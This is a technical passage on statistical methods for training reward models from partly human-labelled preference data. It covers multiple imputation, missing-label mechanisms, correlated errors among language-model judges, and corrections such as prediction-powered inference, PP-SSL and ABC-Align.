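In large datasets, the absolute difference between the standard errors from proper and improper methods is small, because both standard errors are small. In this sense, Debian's *mice.impute.norm.nob.Rd*, the manual page for an improper method in the imputation package mice, is right that the methods differ little. But the ratio between the standard errors depends on f, not on the size of the dataset. Self-training can push f far above what is normal in surveys, and it reached 88% in the Llama 3 run by He and colleagues.

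### What unlabelled pairs can still contribute

Since T = 1/I_h, developers who threw away the 9,000 unlabelled pairs would get the same margin and standard error. Within this model, labels that an imputer derives from the human labels add no information about human preferences, and multiple imputation only stops the standard error from shrinking as if they did.

The model has only one parameter, however, whereas a real reward model has to learn which features of an answer matter. Unlabelled pairs can help it form better representations, the internal descriptions of answers from which it computes rewards. With better representations, it can learn more from each human label about answers it has not seen. This may partly explain why He and colleagues got much higher accuracy from self-training. Unlabelled pairs also show how common each type of comparison is, which matters if the human labels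 over-represent some types.

An outside judge draws on its own training, so its labels could legitimately bring the variance below 1/I_h if the judge has no consistent bias.

### Making the label sets for a reward model

For a small imputer, Debian's *mice.impute.logreg.Rd*, the manual page for yes-or-no data in the same package, gives a four-step procedure: fit a logistic regression, draw new coefficients from a normal distribution around the fitted ones, compute each missing case's probability, and compare that probability with a random number between 0 and 1 to decide the label.

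Drawing new coefficients this way is impractical for a network with billions of parameters. *Categorical data*, another part of van Buuren's textbook, describes using the bootstrap instead, which mimics collecting new data by sampling the existing data with replacement. The imputer's parameters then vary because it is trained on a different sample each time. For preference data, the procedure is as follows.

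1. Draw 1,000 labels at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 human labels. Some will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Refit the imputer on this resample, starting from the same base model each time.
3. For every unlabelled pair, compute the probability that people would prefer the first answer, then draw a hard label with that probability.
4. Combine the drawn labels with the original human labels, not the resampled ones, and train a reward model on the result.
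5. Repeat all of this until there are m label sets and m reward models.

If several comparisons share a prompt or an annotator, the developers should resample whole prompts or annotators, because such labels are not independent.

Refitting the imputer affects the reported standard error much more than the random draw in step 3 does. In the running example, the standard error is 0.069 with both. It would be 0.066 if the developers used each refitted imputer's probabilities as soft labels instead of drawing hard labels, and 0.030 if they drew hard labels but never refitted the imputer.

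Resampling the data does not correct for an imputer that always fills in the most likely value. The most important rule in Näf's *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) is to draw imputed values rather than predict them. One of Näf's simulations estimated a quantile of a variable with missing values, resampling the data and imputing again 30 times. With nearest-neighbour imputation, which predicts each value, nominal 95% intervals contained the true quantile 35% of the time with 1,000 observations and 45.5% with 2,000. All three methods that drew values reached the desired coverage with 2,000 observations. Näf cautions that no deep theory supports the bootstrap for such flexible imputers.

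The probabilities in step 3 must also be calibrated. If the imputer gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 when people prefer it 70–30, the drawn labels will favour that answer too often in every set. Developers can't judge calibration by accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hossain and Milani, 2025) compared six imputation methods for tables of data and found that the accurate methods were often not well calibrated. SoftImpute, which fills gaps by assuming that a few hidden factors explain the table, was competitive on accuracy but poorly calibrated in many settings. MICE, which predicts each column from the others and adds random variation, was calibrated more consistently.

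### Pooling the reward models

In an ordinary regression, the analyst averages the coefficients from the m fits. Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks would produce nonsense, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. The developers can instead pool the networks' outputs. For a given comparison, they compute each reward model's margin, which is the difference between its rewards for the two responses, and apply Rubin's rules to the m margins. They can't pool raw rewards, because each model's rewards include an arbitrary constant, which cancels in the margin.

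Developers can also average predicted probabilities, which gives a different result from averaging margins when the models disagree. Margins of 1 and 5 average 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. Their separate probabilities, 73% and 99%, average 86%, which is less extreme because it reflects the disagreement. But in the running example both methods give 70%, so the developers still have to report the variance alongside the probability.

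W is harder to obtain, since a large network has no simple formula for the variance of its margins. Analysts without such a formula sometimes bootstrap each completed dataset, which here would mean training many more reward models. When most labels are imputed, leaving W out makes little difference. In the running example, the square root of B is 0.065, close to the 0.069 obtained with W included. With few imputed labels, W would account for most of the variance, and the developers would need to estimate it.

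Even without W, 20 label sets require 20 refits of the imputer and 20 trained reward models. No published experiment appears to test proper multiple imputation on a language-model reward model. The closest work is on uncertainty-aware reward models in general. *RewardUQ* evaluates these models for accuracy and calibration, and describes their target as the uncertainty from limited preference data. The case for redrawing labels therefore rests on statistical theory and on tests of language models as imputers in other settings.

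### When the imputer and the reward model contradict each other

Rubin's rules can fail even if the imputation model and the analysis model are each reasonable. Xiao-Li Meng introduced the concept of congeniality in 1994 to explain why. Bartlett and Hughes (2019), in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, describe it roughly as a question of whether the imputation and the analysis make different assumptions about the data. More exactly, the two are congenial if a single Bayesian model could have produced both the imputer's distribution for the missing labels and the analysis's estimates and variances.

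Congeniality is usually hard to prove. According to *Clustering with missing data* (2021), it is sufficient for imputation and analysis to use the same variables and the same model. Self-training comes close to meeting this condition when the imputer and the final reward model share an architecture and take the same text as input, but imputing labels with an outside judge usually doesn't.

The most harmful mismatch occurs when the imputer leaves out something that the reward model is supposed to learn. *Multiple imputation in data that grow over time* (2019) explains that the imputed values are then falsely unrelated to the omitted variable. Mixing them with real observations weakens the estimated relationship. In the example of the 90% preference for answers that cite a source, suppose the imputer is given the answers without their citations. When two answers differ only in a citation, it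 gives each a 50% chance of winning. With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 imputed ones, the answer with the citation wins 54% of the comparisons, and the margin for a citation falls from 2.20 to 0.16. Drawing more sets of labels would not help, because every set would contain the same mistake.

Such omissions are common. *The Role of Congeniality in Multiple Imputation for Doubly Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a 2012 study of treatment effects whose imputation model left out the treatment. That study attributed its weak results to poor model fit, but the omission was the more likely cause.

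It is safer for the imputer's model to be richer than the reward model. Murray reports a general result by Xie and Meng that the usual intervals are generally valid, though they may be too wide, when the imputer's model is richer than the analyst's. Their validity is not guaranteed when the imputer's model is poorer. The result assumes that the imputer's model is rich enough to contain the truth and that the analysis uses its data efficiently.

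Xie and Meng also offer a conservative replacement for T that remains valid without congeniality. For a single quantity and many sets of labels, the analyst adds the square roots of W and B and squares the sum. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 0.087, about a quarter more than the correct 0.069.

Bartlett and Hughes show that the order of the steps also matters. Analysts who impute first and then bootstrap each completed dataset generally get the wrong variance when the models are uncongenial. If they instead bootstrap the original data and then impute within each resample, they can get a valid variance from the spread of the final estimates, without Rubin's rules. In earlier simulations that Bartlett and Hughes discuss, imputing first and pooling the bootstrap estimates gave nominal 95% intervals with coverage between 89% and 92% in a difficult setting. Bootstrapping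 first gave coverage close to 95%, although it was as low as 90% for one parameter.

To use this order for preference data, the developers would resample all the pairs, labelled and unlabelled, and train the reward model on the resampled human labels too. The computation required is a serious obstacle. Statisticians generally recommend at least 200 resamples to estimate a variance and 1,000 for an interval based on percentiles, with several imputations in each. Bartlett and Hughes recommend a variant that needs less computation. It uses only two imputations per resample and separates the noise between the two from the variation across resamples. With 200 resamples, the developers would still have to train 400 reward models. The method also requires the estimate to approach the truth as data accumulate, so it can't make up for the missing citations.

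### Asking one judge several times

When a language model judges the same pair several times, its verdicts vary only through the random sampling of its output, because its parameters are the same in every call. Developers who treat these verdicts as multiple imputations therefore leave out uncertainty about the judge's parameters.

In the best case, a judge would favour the first answer in 70% of its calls, matching the human preference, and the reported standard error would be 0.030, the same as for a fixed imputer. If the judge always picks the answer that most people prefer, all the label sets are identical and B is zero.

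Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested how well repeated answers reflect missing information. He took questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and cut the passage to five lengths, from complete to absent. For each of 400 passages, he put one question to gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ten times at each length. He then computed two measures of uncertainty. Confidence was the share of the ten answers that went to the most common one. Entropy was

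H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of each distinct answer. It is zero when all ten agree and rises as they spread out.

A good measure should show more uncertainty as the passage gets shorter. Entropy did, but confidence stayed too high. On 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% as text was removed, yet the most common answer still accounted for 52% of the draws. Across all 400 questions, with half the passage left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and confidence explained 19%.

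Entropy would lose its advantage over confidence for preference labels. It is useful when there are many possible wrong answers, but a judge comparing two answers has only two possible verdicts. In that case, as van Buuren notes, confidence and entropy convey the same information.

Both measures also failed on some questions. In 41 of the 400 cases (10.2%), the model was right with the full passage but repeatedly gave the same wrong answer without it. When asked what "AFC" stands for without the passage about American football, the model kept giving the name of the Asian football body. Repetition can't reveal such errors because the answers don't vary. The experiment is only an analogy to multiple imputation, because the missing item was a passage rather than a label and van Buuren did not estimate W or T.

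The developers can make better use of a judge by giving its verdicts as input to a small imputer fitted to the human labels. The imputer estimates how often people agree with each verdict on each type of pair. If the developers resample the human labels and refit the imputer for each set, the probabilities would change from set to set, but the judge would need to give each verdict only once. The sets would then reflect the uncertainty about how far to trust the judge, as estimated from 1,000 comparisons.

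### Language models filling in survey answers

The closest large-scale test of language models against Rubin's standard comes from opinion surveys. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, took samples of 500 respondents, deleted half the answers to one question, and filled them in with different methods. They estimated how strongly the answers were related to political ideology and checked whether the 95% interval contained the value from the full pool of respondents. The main comparison covered 140 questions and used five imputations for each multiple-imputation method.

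Only one of the methods, predictive mean matching, was proper. The software draws new regression coefficients for each set and fills each gap with the real answer of a respondent whose predicted answer is similar. The language models received each respondent's details, with or without 100 similar respondents as examples, and returned a probability for every possible answer. Holtdirk and colleagues drew the imputations from those probabilities.

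| Method | Coverage, answers deleted at random | Interval width, answers deleted at random | Coverage, deletion linked to ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imputation, incomplete cases dropped | 95.7% | 0.231 | 91.4% |
| Predictive mean matching | 95.7% | 0.232 | 95.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 90.6% | 0.194 | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 84.3% | 0.205 | 78.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76.3% | 0.181 | 65.1% |
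| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 63.6% | 0.183 | 59.6% |

When answers were deleted purely by chance, proper imputation gave intervals almost exactly as wide as those from dropping the incomplete cases. This fits the result T = 1/I_h, in which imputed values add no information of their own. The language models gave narrower intervals that missed the true value more often. When deletion depended on ideology, proper imputation kept its coverage with wider intervals (0.272). Dropping the incomplete cases gave narrower intervals (0.213) and lost coverage. Imputation can therefore be worthwhile when human labels are concentrated on certain kinds of comparison.

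However, biased estimates may explain the language models' low coverage, so it is not clear evidence against improper draws. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times for two questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the intervals were wide enough for the sampling variability, but the estimates were biased. Murray quotes a similar observation by the statistician Jerome Reiter, who more often traced very low coverage to biased imputations than to faulty variances. The bias also depended on the subject. Coverage for gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples fell to 76% on its worst survey topic, while coverage for predictive mean matching never fell below 86% in the 14 surveys of the main comparison.

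The survey experiment was missing only half the values of one variable. At that share, the one-parameter model predicts that a fixed imputer still captures 75% of the variance, so improper draws would do moderate harm. They would do much more harm in a preference dataset with 90% of its labels imputed.

### All uncertainty as missing data

Some statisticians take the idea further and treat every unknown parameter as a missing-data problem. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that people are uncertain about a parameter only because they haven't seen the rest of the population, since with every observation they could compute it exactly. To express that uncertainty, they can simulate the unseen observations many times and compute the parameter each time.

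In the running example, the developers would begin with 700 of 1,000 labels favouring the first answer and draw the next label with probability 0.7. If it favours the first answer, the share becomes 701 of 1,001, and the next draw uses that share. After thousands of draws, the share settles at a different value in each run. After 9,000 draws, the margins from different runs have a standard deviation of about 0.065, the square root of B. With further draws, this standard deviation approaches 0.069, the standard error from the human labels.

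Each run of 9,000 draws is a properly imputed label set. Updating the share after every draw has the same effect as drawing the imputer's parameters first. If the developers kept the probability at 0.7 throughout, the standard deviation would be only 0.021.

The method works because the share is a martingale under random draws, which means it can move up or down but its expected next value equals its current value. Rounding breaks this condition by pushing the share up to the same 97% in every run.

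For standard Bayesian models, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that simulating the unseen data gives the usual posterior distribution, which describes what is known about a parameter. To illustrate this, Fong and colleagues took ten observations from a normal distribution and simulated 1,000 more in each run. The resulting means closely matched the exact posterior. Their own method doesn't require a prior distribution over parameters and starts instead from a rule for predicting the next observation. This suits machine learning, where developers have good predictive models but can rarely say what they believe about a network's weights.

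The same approach can guide decisions. In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider a system that recommends new articles to a stream of readers. Before each recommendation, a model trained on earlier days' articles generates all the reader responses that the system hasn't observed. The system fits a policy to this completed dataset, uses it for one recommendation, records the real response and repeats the process. It can therefore recommend any article that is the best choice under some plausible completion. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the recommendations fall short of those from a policy fitted to the complete data. The generating model affects this bound only through its prediction loss on past data.

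## Correcting labels that are wrong in a consistent direction

Drawing more label sets can't reveal an error that every set shares, because such an error adds nothing to the between-imputation variance B. A shared error can come from the human labels, if people who give labels have different preferences from people who don't, or from the judge, which may favour one kind of response regardless of what people think of it. Developers can correct a judge by comparing its labels with human ones, but the correction is only as good as the human labels, so it matters why some human labels are missing.

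### Why a label is missing

For any comparison, let x stand for what the developers have recorded (the prompt, the two answers, perhaps a judge's verdict) and y for the human preference. Let S be 1 if a person labelled the comparison and 0 if not. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data can be missing.

- Labels are **missing completely at random** if P(S = 1 | x, y) is the same for every comparison. This holds if developers pick the pairs for annotation by lottery.
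- Labels are **missing at random**, the usual assumption in multiple imputation, if P(S = 1 | x, y) = P(S = 1 | x). For example, developers might send half of all coding prompts to annotators but only a twentieth of the others. The labelled pairs then contain too much coding, but they are a fair sample within each prompt type, so an imputer that uses the prompt type can still fill the gaps correctly.
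- Labels are **missing not at random** if the probability depends on y even among comparisons with the same x, as when annotators skip close calls.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for comparisons between chatbots. It assumes that labels are missing at random and that every comparison has some chance of getting a human label (positivity). Without positivity, the data contain no evidence of what people think of the comparisons they never see.

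When undecided people skip a comparison, the recorded preference can be much too strong. Suppose 100 people compare an answer that has a worked example with one that doesn't. Fifty have a clear preference and favour the worked example 45 to 5. The other fifty can hardly tell the answers apart and would split 25 to 25. If all 100 answered, 70% would choose the worked example. If the undecided fifty skip the question, the recorded share is 90%, and the margin is 2.20 instead of 0.85.

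People who prefer one answer may also respond more often than people who prefer the other. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer the first answer and 90% of them respond, while only 60% of the other 400 do. The developers receive 540 labels for the first answer and 240 for the second, so the observed share is 69% instead of 60%. The margin doubles, from 0.41 to 0.81. The excess is the log of the ratio of the two response rates, log(0.9/0.6), and collecting more labels in the same way would not reduce it.

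Of the 220 people who didn't respond, only 60 (27%) prefer the first answer. An imputer trained on the responses would give that answer about 69% of the missing labels in every set. The developers can't detect this mistake from the observed data, because they would have received the same 540 and 240 labels if 69% of people preferred the first answer and both sides responded at a rate of 78%. To distinguish the two cases, they could get answers from a random sample of the non-respondents. If they can't, they could report the margin under several assumed ratios of the two sides' response rates. Ratios from 1 to 1.5 would give margins from 0.81 down to 0.41.

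Outsiders can rarely check which mechanism applies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that available datasets typically contain prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps, but often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached annotators.

When users volunteer feedback, whether they leave a label often depends on their preference. *PUID* (2026), on recommender systems, gives the example of people who rate the films they enjoyed and ignore the ones they disliked. The same problem affects reward models trained on user behaviour. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that users often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are. A missing copy is therefore weaker evidence of dissatisfaction in an open-ended conversation than after a factual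 question.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by making an extra assumption. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, study image classification and assume that only an image's category affects whether it has a label. This lets them estimate each category's labelling rate and then the mix of categories among the unlabelled images. In four of five test settings, their estimate was closer to the truth than an earlier method's. The assumption is hard to defend for preferences, because an annotator may skip a comparison because of the prompt, the answers or how close the choice is.

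### What a biased judge is worth

Now suppose that the 1,000 human labels are a random sample and an outside judge labels the other 9,000 pairs. The judge might favour long answers, and therefore answers with a worked example, which tend to be longer. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences for long answers, for answers in a certain position and for a model's own writing among the known biases of language-model judges. It points out that collecting more labels from the same judge does not average out these errors.

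Suppose the judge's log-odds differ from people's by the same unknown amount for all 9,000 pairs, and the developers know only that this amount is zero on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A bias of one standard deviation would move the judge's share for the first answer from 70% to 63% or 76%, which is not extreme.

The judge's labels alone give an estimate of the margin with two sources of error. Sampling contributes a variance of 1/I_u, with I_u = 1,890 as before. The shared bias contributes 0.3², or 0.09. The information in the judge's labels is therefore

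1 / (1/I_u + 0.09) = 1 / (0.0005 + 0.09) ≈ 11.

One human label carries 0.21 units of information, so the 9,000 judge labels carry about as much information as 53 human labels. A million judge labels would carry about the same amount, because almost all of the variance comes from the bias. Adding the judge labels to the 1,000 human labels, with the appropriate weight, would reduce the standard error of the margin only from 0.069 to 0.067.

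If the developers ignore the bias and pool all the labels equally, 90% of the bias passes into the estimated margin. The typical error is then about 0.27, but the software reports a standard error of 0.022. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true margin only about 13% of the time.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still be wrong in a consistent direction. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that even a 95% accurate labeller can distort an estimate if its errors are related to the quantities under study. In the running example, if the judge disagreed with people on 5% of pairs, always in favour of the worked example, the preference would rise from 70% to 75% and the margin from 0.85 to 1.10.

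### Why a panel of judges shares its errors

Evidence from several tasks shows that judges tend to make the same errors, so using several judges cancels less of their bias than it would if their biases were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Preference labels have only one possible wrong answer, so two judges that are both wrong always match, and researchers instead check whether judges tend to be wrong on the same items.

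If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to preference judges. Their main panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each, and they tested it on 1,133 comparisons with trusted labels. They also tested commercial models on a subset of 400. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found similar overlap on other tasks.

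| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six commercial and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine-judge panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |
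| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |

The three commercial models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Across the six commercial models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company's models. All nine judges in the nine-judge panel were wrong on the same 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

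Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, found the same pattern in economic measurement. They used models to code newspaper articles for an index of economic policy uncertainty and an index of political news. Errors were most strongly correlated among the leading commercial models. They attribute such correlation to shared architectures, similar training text and tuning towards similar responses, and conclude that agreement between models may reflect a shared bias.

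Treating every vote as separate evidence repeats the counting error from single imputation. Hossain and colleagues drew panels of 100 comparisons and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better answers. The result was significant in 79% of the panels when they counted every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each comparison once.

The formula also shows that a larger panel would help the developers little. Suppose ten judges each have a bias with standard deviation 0.3. If the biases were independent, the panel would be as informative as about 530 human labels. If the biases were correlated at 0.21, that number would fall to about 185, and adding judges could not raise it above about 250. This calculation assumes that judges' biases are as correlated as their errors on single items, but Hossain and colleagues did not measure whether they are.

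The developers also cannot treat each judge's labels as one imputation and rely on the spread between judges. If all the judges are biased by 0.3 in the same direction, their margins agree and the spread is close to zero. A panel can still be more accurate than its members. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of the three commercial judges was right on 93.3% of comparisons, while a single judge averaged 92%.

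### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

Human labels can reveal a judge's bias if the judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled. The procedure is short.

1. The developers choose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs at random and have people label them.
2. The judge labels all 10,000 pairs without access to the human labels.
3. On the 1,000 shared pairs, the developers compute how far the judge's average differs from the human average.
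4. They subtract this difference from the judge's average on the other 9,000 pairs.

Suppose the shared pairs come out as follows.

| | Judge picks first answer | Judge picks second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human picks first answer | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Human picks second answer | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge picks the first answer 80% of the time and people pick it 70% of the time, so the judge's rate is 10 percentage points too high. If the judge picks the first answer in 81% of the other 9,000 pairs, subtracting this error gives a corrected estimate of 71%. Pooling all the labels without a correction would give 80% and a margin of 1.38.

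The correction also has a sampling error, because the developers measure it on only 1,000 pairs. The correction is useful if the judge's verdicts predict human choices on individual pairs. In this table they do, since people choose the first answer in 85% of the pairs where the judge picks it and in 10% of the others. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 1,420 human labels. If the judge had the same averages but its verdicts were unrelated to individual human choices, the correction would only add noise. The estimate would then be as precise as one from about 540 human labels, which is worse than using the 1,000 human labels without the judge.

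Developers can avoid this loss by giving the judge's contribution a weight λ. The estimate becomes

human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled pairs − judge's average on labelled pairs).

The estimate uses only the human labels at λ = 0 and applies the full correction at λ = 1. The best λ here is about 0.68, which lowers the standard error of the margin from 0.069 to 0.054 and makes the estimate as precise as one from about 1,630 human labels. If the verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the best λ is zero.

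### The prediction-powered loss

The same correction works on a training loss. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, build on prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 for estimating quantities from a few true labels and many predicted ones. Its loss is

L = L_human + λ (L_judge,unlabelled − L_judge,labelled).

L_human is the average loss on the human-labelled pairs with their human labels. L_judge,labelled is the average loss on the same pairs with the judge's labels, and L_judge,unlabelled is the average loss on the remaining pairs with the judge's labels. If the developers chose the human-labelled pairs at random, the two judge terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave the expected loss under human labels, whatever the judge's biases.

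The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to a pair's margin is σ(margin) minus the label. Subtracting the judge's gradient from the human gradient on the same pair cancels σ(margin) and leaves the judge's label minus the human label. At λ = 1, the unlabelled pairs therefore move the reward model towards the judge's preferences, and the labelled pairs move it away from them wherever the judge and the human disagree.

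A flexible network can exploit the subtraction. If the human picked the first answer of a pair and the judge picked the second, that pair contributes

−log σ(margin) + λ log(1 − σ(margin)),

which falls without limit as the margin grows. Unlabelled pairs of the same type normally restrain the margin, but they can't do so if the network memorizes individual labelled pairs. Developers therefore need to limit overfitting even though the loss is unbiased.

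This loss belongs to a family of doubly robust methods, which statisticians developed for missing data and for estimating the effects of treatments. A doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction for every item and then adds a correction from the observed items:

average of [ prediction + (S/π) × (label − prediction) ].

Here π is the item's probability of getting a human label. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are right. When developers use a lottery to choose which pairs humans label, they know π exactly. Carlson and Dell prove that the estimate is then right on average for any fixed imputation rule, because S/π averages to 1 and the prediction cancels. Better predictions then make the estimate more precise but don't change its average.

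In the running example π is 0.1, so the correction gives each labelled pair a weight of 10. Rearranging the formula gives the weighted estimate above with λ = N/(N + n), or 0.9. The prediction-powered and doubly robust losses therefore differ only in λ.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "doubly robust" for a policy-training method that tolerates an error in either the preference model or the reference policy. The method takes the human labels in its dataset as given, so the term doesn't imply protection against a bad judge here.

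Large networks learn from small batches, so Shoham and colleagues apply the correction to the gradient at every step. They call the method PP-SSL. For n labelled and N unlabelled examples per batch, they derive the weight that minimizes an upper bound on the gradient's variance:

λ* = 1/(1 + n/N) × σ² / (σ² + σ_e²).

σ² is the variance of the gradients from human labels, and σ_e² is the variance of the difference between those gradients and the ones from the judge's labels. As the judge improves, σ_e² falls and its weight rises. Developers don't know these variances in advance, so PP-SSL adjusts λ during training to keep the squared length of the gradient small. In experiments on regression and classification, it outperformed uncorrected training and methods with a preset λ when the labelling model did badly on one subgroup.

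### Accepting some bias: ABC-Align

The number of human labels still limits how precise an unbiased correction can be. In the running example, 1,000 human labels combined with unlimited judge labels would give at most the precision of 1,750 human labels. Frankel and colleagues derive this limit in general and propose ABC-Align to get past it by allowing a controlled amount of bias.

Their method combines three gradients:

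g = a · g_human + b · g_judge,unlabelled + (1 − a − b) · g_judge,labelled.

PP-SSL is the special case a = 1 with b = λ. Training only on the judge's labels for the unlabelled pairs is a = 0 and b = 1. Let B_J be the size of the judge's bias, meaning the difference between the expected gradients under judge labels and human labels. The bias of the combination is (1 − a)B_J, so only a controls it, while b affects only the variance. The expected squared error of the gradient is

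(1 − a)² B_J² + [ (1 − a − b)² σ_J² + a² σ² + 2a(1 − a − b)C ] / n + b² σ_J² / N.

The first term is the squared bias. The second comes from the human-labelled pairs, and the third comes from the unlabelled pairs and is negligible when N is large. Here σ² and σ_J² are the variances of the gradients under human and judge labels, and C is the covariance between the two gradients.

Setting a = 1 removes the bias, but the variance then cannot fall below S/n, where S = σ² − C²/σ_J² is the variation in the human gradients that the judge's gradients can't predict. Only more human labels (a larger n) lower this limit. Frankel and colleagues cite a related 2025 proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the required number of true labels by more than half.

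With many unlabelled pairs, the best weight on the human gradient is

a* = B_J² / (B_J² + S/n).

In the table of 1,000 shared pairs, σ² is 0.21, σ_J² is 0.16 and C is 0.12, so S is 0.12. The judge's bias is 0.10, which makes a* about 0.99, so ABC-Align would behave almost exactly like an unbiased method. If the bias were 0.01 and the other quantities stayed the same, a* would be about 0.45 and the expected squared error would fall by more than half.

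ABC-Align therefore helps most when the judge's bias is small compared with the noise in the human labels, which is also when developers can't measure the bias well. With 1,000 shared pairs, the standard error of the measured bias is 1.1 percentage points, so a bias of one point would usually go undetected. The method leaves about half of that bias in the estimate. A nominal 95% interval based only on the remaining sampling variance would be too narrow and would contain the true value about 81% of the time.

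The trade is more worthwhile when the reward model has to learn many separate preferences. If the 1,000 human labels are spread evenly over 100 topics, each topic has only ten. An unbiased correction within a single topic has a typical error of at least 11 percentage points, and a* falls to about 0.45 even for a judge with a bias of 10 points.

Developers don't know B_J, S or the other quantities, so ABC-Align learns a and b during training. Minimizing the gradient's length, as PP-SSL does to choose λ, would not work for a, because a biased gradient can be short but inaccurate. Frankel and colleagues add a correction term, which they estimate by splitting each batch of human-labelled pairs in half and comparing the halves.

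### What the reward-model experiments found

In their main experiment, Frankel and colleagues froze a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and trained only the final layer, which produces the reward, on about 78,000 pairs from Skywork's public preference data. They kept the original labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and treated these as the human labels. For the rest, they made judge labels by flipping each original label with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%.

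ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine combinations. In the hardest, with 1% of the labels kept and 20% of the others flipped, it predicted 77% of held-out labels correctly. PP-SSL reached 70%, and training on the kept labels alone reached 64%. Pooling all the labels without correction worked well when few were wrong but fell behind as more were flipped.

Random flips are a mild test of bias because they don't favour long answers or any other style, but they pull every margin towards zero. If people prefer the first answer 70% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped, the share of labels favouring that answer falls to 62% and the margin falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Most labels still favour the first answer, so a model could learn the wrong probability without becoming less accurate at picking the preferred answer.

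Frankel and colleagues also tested real labelling models, which disagreed with the original labels mostly on style, such as length and formatting. They kept 5% of the labels in these runs.

| Labelling model | Agreement with original labels | Kept labels only | Pooled without correction | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
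| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Randomly initialized reward layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align again did best in every row, including with the biased models. The gain of five percentage points in the last row is surprising, because labels at chance level should carry almost no information about preferences. This may be because random labels pull the margins towards zero, which limits overfitting to the few kept labels. If so, the gain comes from shrinking the rewards and not from information in the judge's labels.

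The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. In a separate test with 5% of the labels kept and 10% of the others flipped, ABC-Align reached about 68% and PP-SSL about 64%. Both methods scored higher in the hardest setting of the main experiment, even though it had fewer true labels and more wrong ones. The ranking of the methods carried over to other tasks. When Frankel and colleagues trained a policy directly on preferences with 5% of the labels kept, ABC-Align scored 72%, PP-SSL 69%, pooling 67% and the kept labels alone 64%.

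All the reward-model results measure accuracy, not calibration. The theory doesn't establish calibration either, because it bounds the gradient's error during training but gives no standard error for the trained model's reward margins.

### Choosing which comparisons people label

Each of these corrections needs human labels with known selection probabilities, so several 2026 papers treat collecting preferences as part of the missing-data problem. They cover ranking models and estimating statistical quantities, not training reward models, but the same reasoning applies to choosing which pairs people should label.

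Frauen and colleagues estimate chatbot rankings by combining predicted preferences with a doubly robust correction. The predictions can come from a language-model judge of any quality. They also derive labelling probabilities that make the confidence intervals as narrow as possible for a given budget, so people label more of the comparisons that most improve the ranking.

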